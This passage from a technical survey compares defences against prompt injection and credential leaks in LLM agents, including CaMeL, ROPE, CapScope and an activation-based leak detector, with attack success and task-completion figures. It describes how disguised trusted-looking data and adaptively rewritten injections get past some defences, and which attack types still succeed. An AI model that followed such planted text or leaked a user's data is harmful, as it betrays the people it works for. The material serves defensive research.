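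These numbers are less impressive than they look, because random forgeries should fail against any correctly implemented signature and the 1.5 actions are those the scenarios had assigned to the helper. The test shows that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but it involved no live language model and doesn't show that anyone can choose good limits for real tasks. An attacker who can present the helper's identity can use a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

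CapScope, Bouras and colleagues' system, provides better evidence because a live model chose the actions. Before any agent reads the project's contents, a model uses the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the task needs. Ordinary code turns this prediction into an upper limit on permissions. Each helper then receives only some of the permissions within that limit. For example, the helper that runs the tests can't edit source code, which a different helper does.

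| Restriction | Attacks carried out, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The separate permissions prevented most of the attacks that the shared policy allowed, without further reducing the number of completed repairs. However, agents took more than twice as long as they did with no restrictions. Part of the delay came from agents repeatedly retrying a blocked action, which a person could have stopped after the first refusal. All three successful attacks came through a file of agent instructions that the software loads automatically.

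CapScope isn't meant to keep data confidential. An agent allowed to read one file and write another can still copy private information from the first to the second, so narrower tokens don't prevent the leak from the customer database.

### Following data from its source to an action

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to prevent planted text from choosing the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how the design divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model extracts values from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't call tools.

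CaMeL runs the program step by step, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels against a policy before a tool call. In the repository example, the program might read the bug report, have the quarantined model summarize it, and edit a file. The planted comment can distort the summary, but it can't add a database query to the program. If the developer's task does require customer data, the data keeps its label, and CaMeL can block it from being put in a public comment.

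Choi and colleagues tested how much of this protection depends on the labels. Their attacks disguised the attacker's data as trusted information, for example by making a comment appear to come from a project's maintainer, and contained no instructions. Against an undefended agent running GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injections. CaMeL's two-model design without labels still let through 25.0%. Its normal mode let through 23.1%, partly because a bug removed labels from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped all of the attacks.

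Strict tracking leaves many tasks unfinished. The agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 36.5% with CaMeL in strict mode. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a newly generated set of attacks. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A filter that screens incoming text let through 7.5% of the attacks and kept task completion at 90%. These five figures from the paper are all multiples of 2.5 points, so the set may have had as few as 40 cases, in which case the two defences differed by only two attacks.

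The filter may also score worse against an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite injections repeatedly, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. One filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

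*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also slow, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary agent's tool calls. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL.

### Checking where each value came from

Some newer designs still track sources but let the agent plan as it goes. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the sensitive parts of each tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a model uses the user's request to set which sources each of these values may come from. These might be the request alone, or might also include an authenticated sender the user named or the user's own records. During the task, ordinary code checks that each value appears in a permitted source. Planted text can influence which calls the agent attempts, but rewording that text can't change where a value came from.

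ROPE kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did, although the tests used different models and tasks.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | None | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | ROPE | 0.3% | 36.7% |

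ROPE was tested on open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan, and CaMeL completed none of them. Across four models, 0.2–0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE, and agents using it completed up to 84% of the tasks that an undefended agent completed. These models are now old, and stronger ones might complete more tasks with either design.

ROPE refuses some legitimate actions because it can't tell them from attacks. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could have altered the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. The user could have avoided the refusal by giving the account number in the request.

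The 51 attacks that still succeeded across all the tests show the limits of source checks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which involved no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the user had approved, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on material that an attacker could write. The 21 cases closely resemble the flaw hidden in the requested fix, because in both the destination is correct and the agent must be free to choose the text to do its work.

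Vague requests make all of this worse. The AutoDojo tests grouped requests by how much the agent's task depends on outside material. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user made a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 43–64% for more specific requests. "Fix the bug described in this report" also leaves much of the task up to whoever wrote the report.

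### Labels that prevent leaks between services

ROPE checks where sensitive values come from, but it doesn't stop private information from appearing in free text. Preventing the database leak requires a rule about where information may go. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for browser agents, combines two such rules. Untrusted information may not influence an important action, such as a payment, and private information may reach only websites authorised to receive it. For tools that only send data, meeting either rule is enough. An agent that has read nothing untrusted can therefore send a private file wherever the user asks. Once it has read the planted comment, it may send the customer's record only to a site authorised to receive it, so it can't post the record in a public comment.

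This works because the broker, or another program outside the model, tracks the whole session. *SPA* (2026) describes the usual method, which combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each new call against the combined label. Rules attached to a single secret can't do this because they have no record of what the agent learned by using other secrets.

The combined label only gets stricter as the agent reads more. After an hour of work, an agent may have seen both private files and untrusted web pages, and the rules then block most of what it tries to send. *APPA* lets the agent inspect untrusted material in a separate, confined context, so that reading one web page doesn't restrict the rest of the session.

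*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that tracks specific private records instead of labelling the whole context. When the agent writes or shares something, the system allows trusted destinations and blocks untrusted ones. In other cases, it can have a separate model check whether the text draws on those records. In one example, that model blocked a note based on a client's diagnosis, and the agent wrote a more general one instead. This approach interferes less with ordinary work, but some decisions depend on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

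### Detecting a leak inside the model

A different approach looks for signs of a leak in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, studied agents whose context contains real credentials. Their detector takes the activations from the last quarter of the layers just before the model starts to answer, measures how far they differ from those for harmless requests, and passes the result to a small neural network. It can raise an alarm before the model outputs anything, so encoding a credential in the answer doesn't hide the attempt.

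On a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998, the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless request. Searching the model's output for the key scored 0.73. The detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless requests. In a broader test, it caught 88% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 requests would produce about 1,500 false alarms and 88 correct ones, so an owner couldn't investigate every alarm by hand.

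The results come from a controlled setting in which the researchers knew where the credentials were. The detector needs access to the model's activations, so only the developers of most commercial models could use it on them. It also doesn't cover credentials that the agent puts in tool calls, which is how an injected agent would usually send a key out. The detector is most relevant to agents that can read credentials in plaintext, because a model can't leak a key that a broker keeps out of its context. It has not been shown to detect in-policy misuse.

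Chauhan and Revankar also plant fake credentials, called honeytokens, in the context. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker leaks one at random, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance of missing a fake credential that has leaked. With one real key, nine fakes and a β of 1%, this is about 89%. It falls sharply if the attacker can work out which key the agent's tools really use.

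A broker's placeholder can also serve as an alarm, with no real key beside it. A request that carries a GitHub placeholder to any host except GitHub is either a mistake or an attack, and the broker can stop the session when it detects one. A steered agent that sends the placeholder only to GitHub won't set off this alarm.
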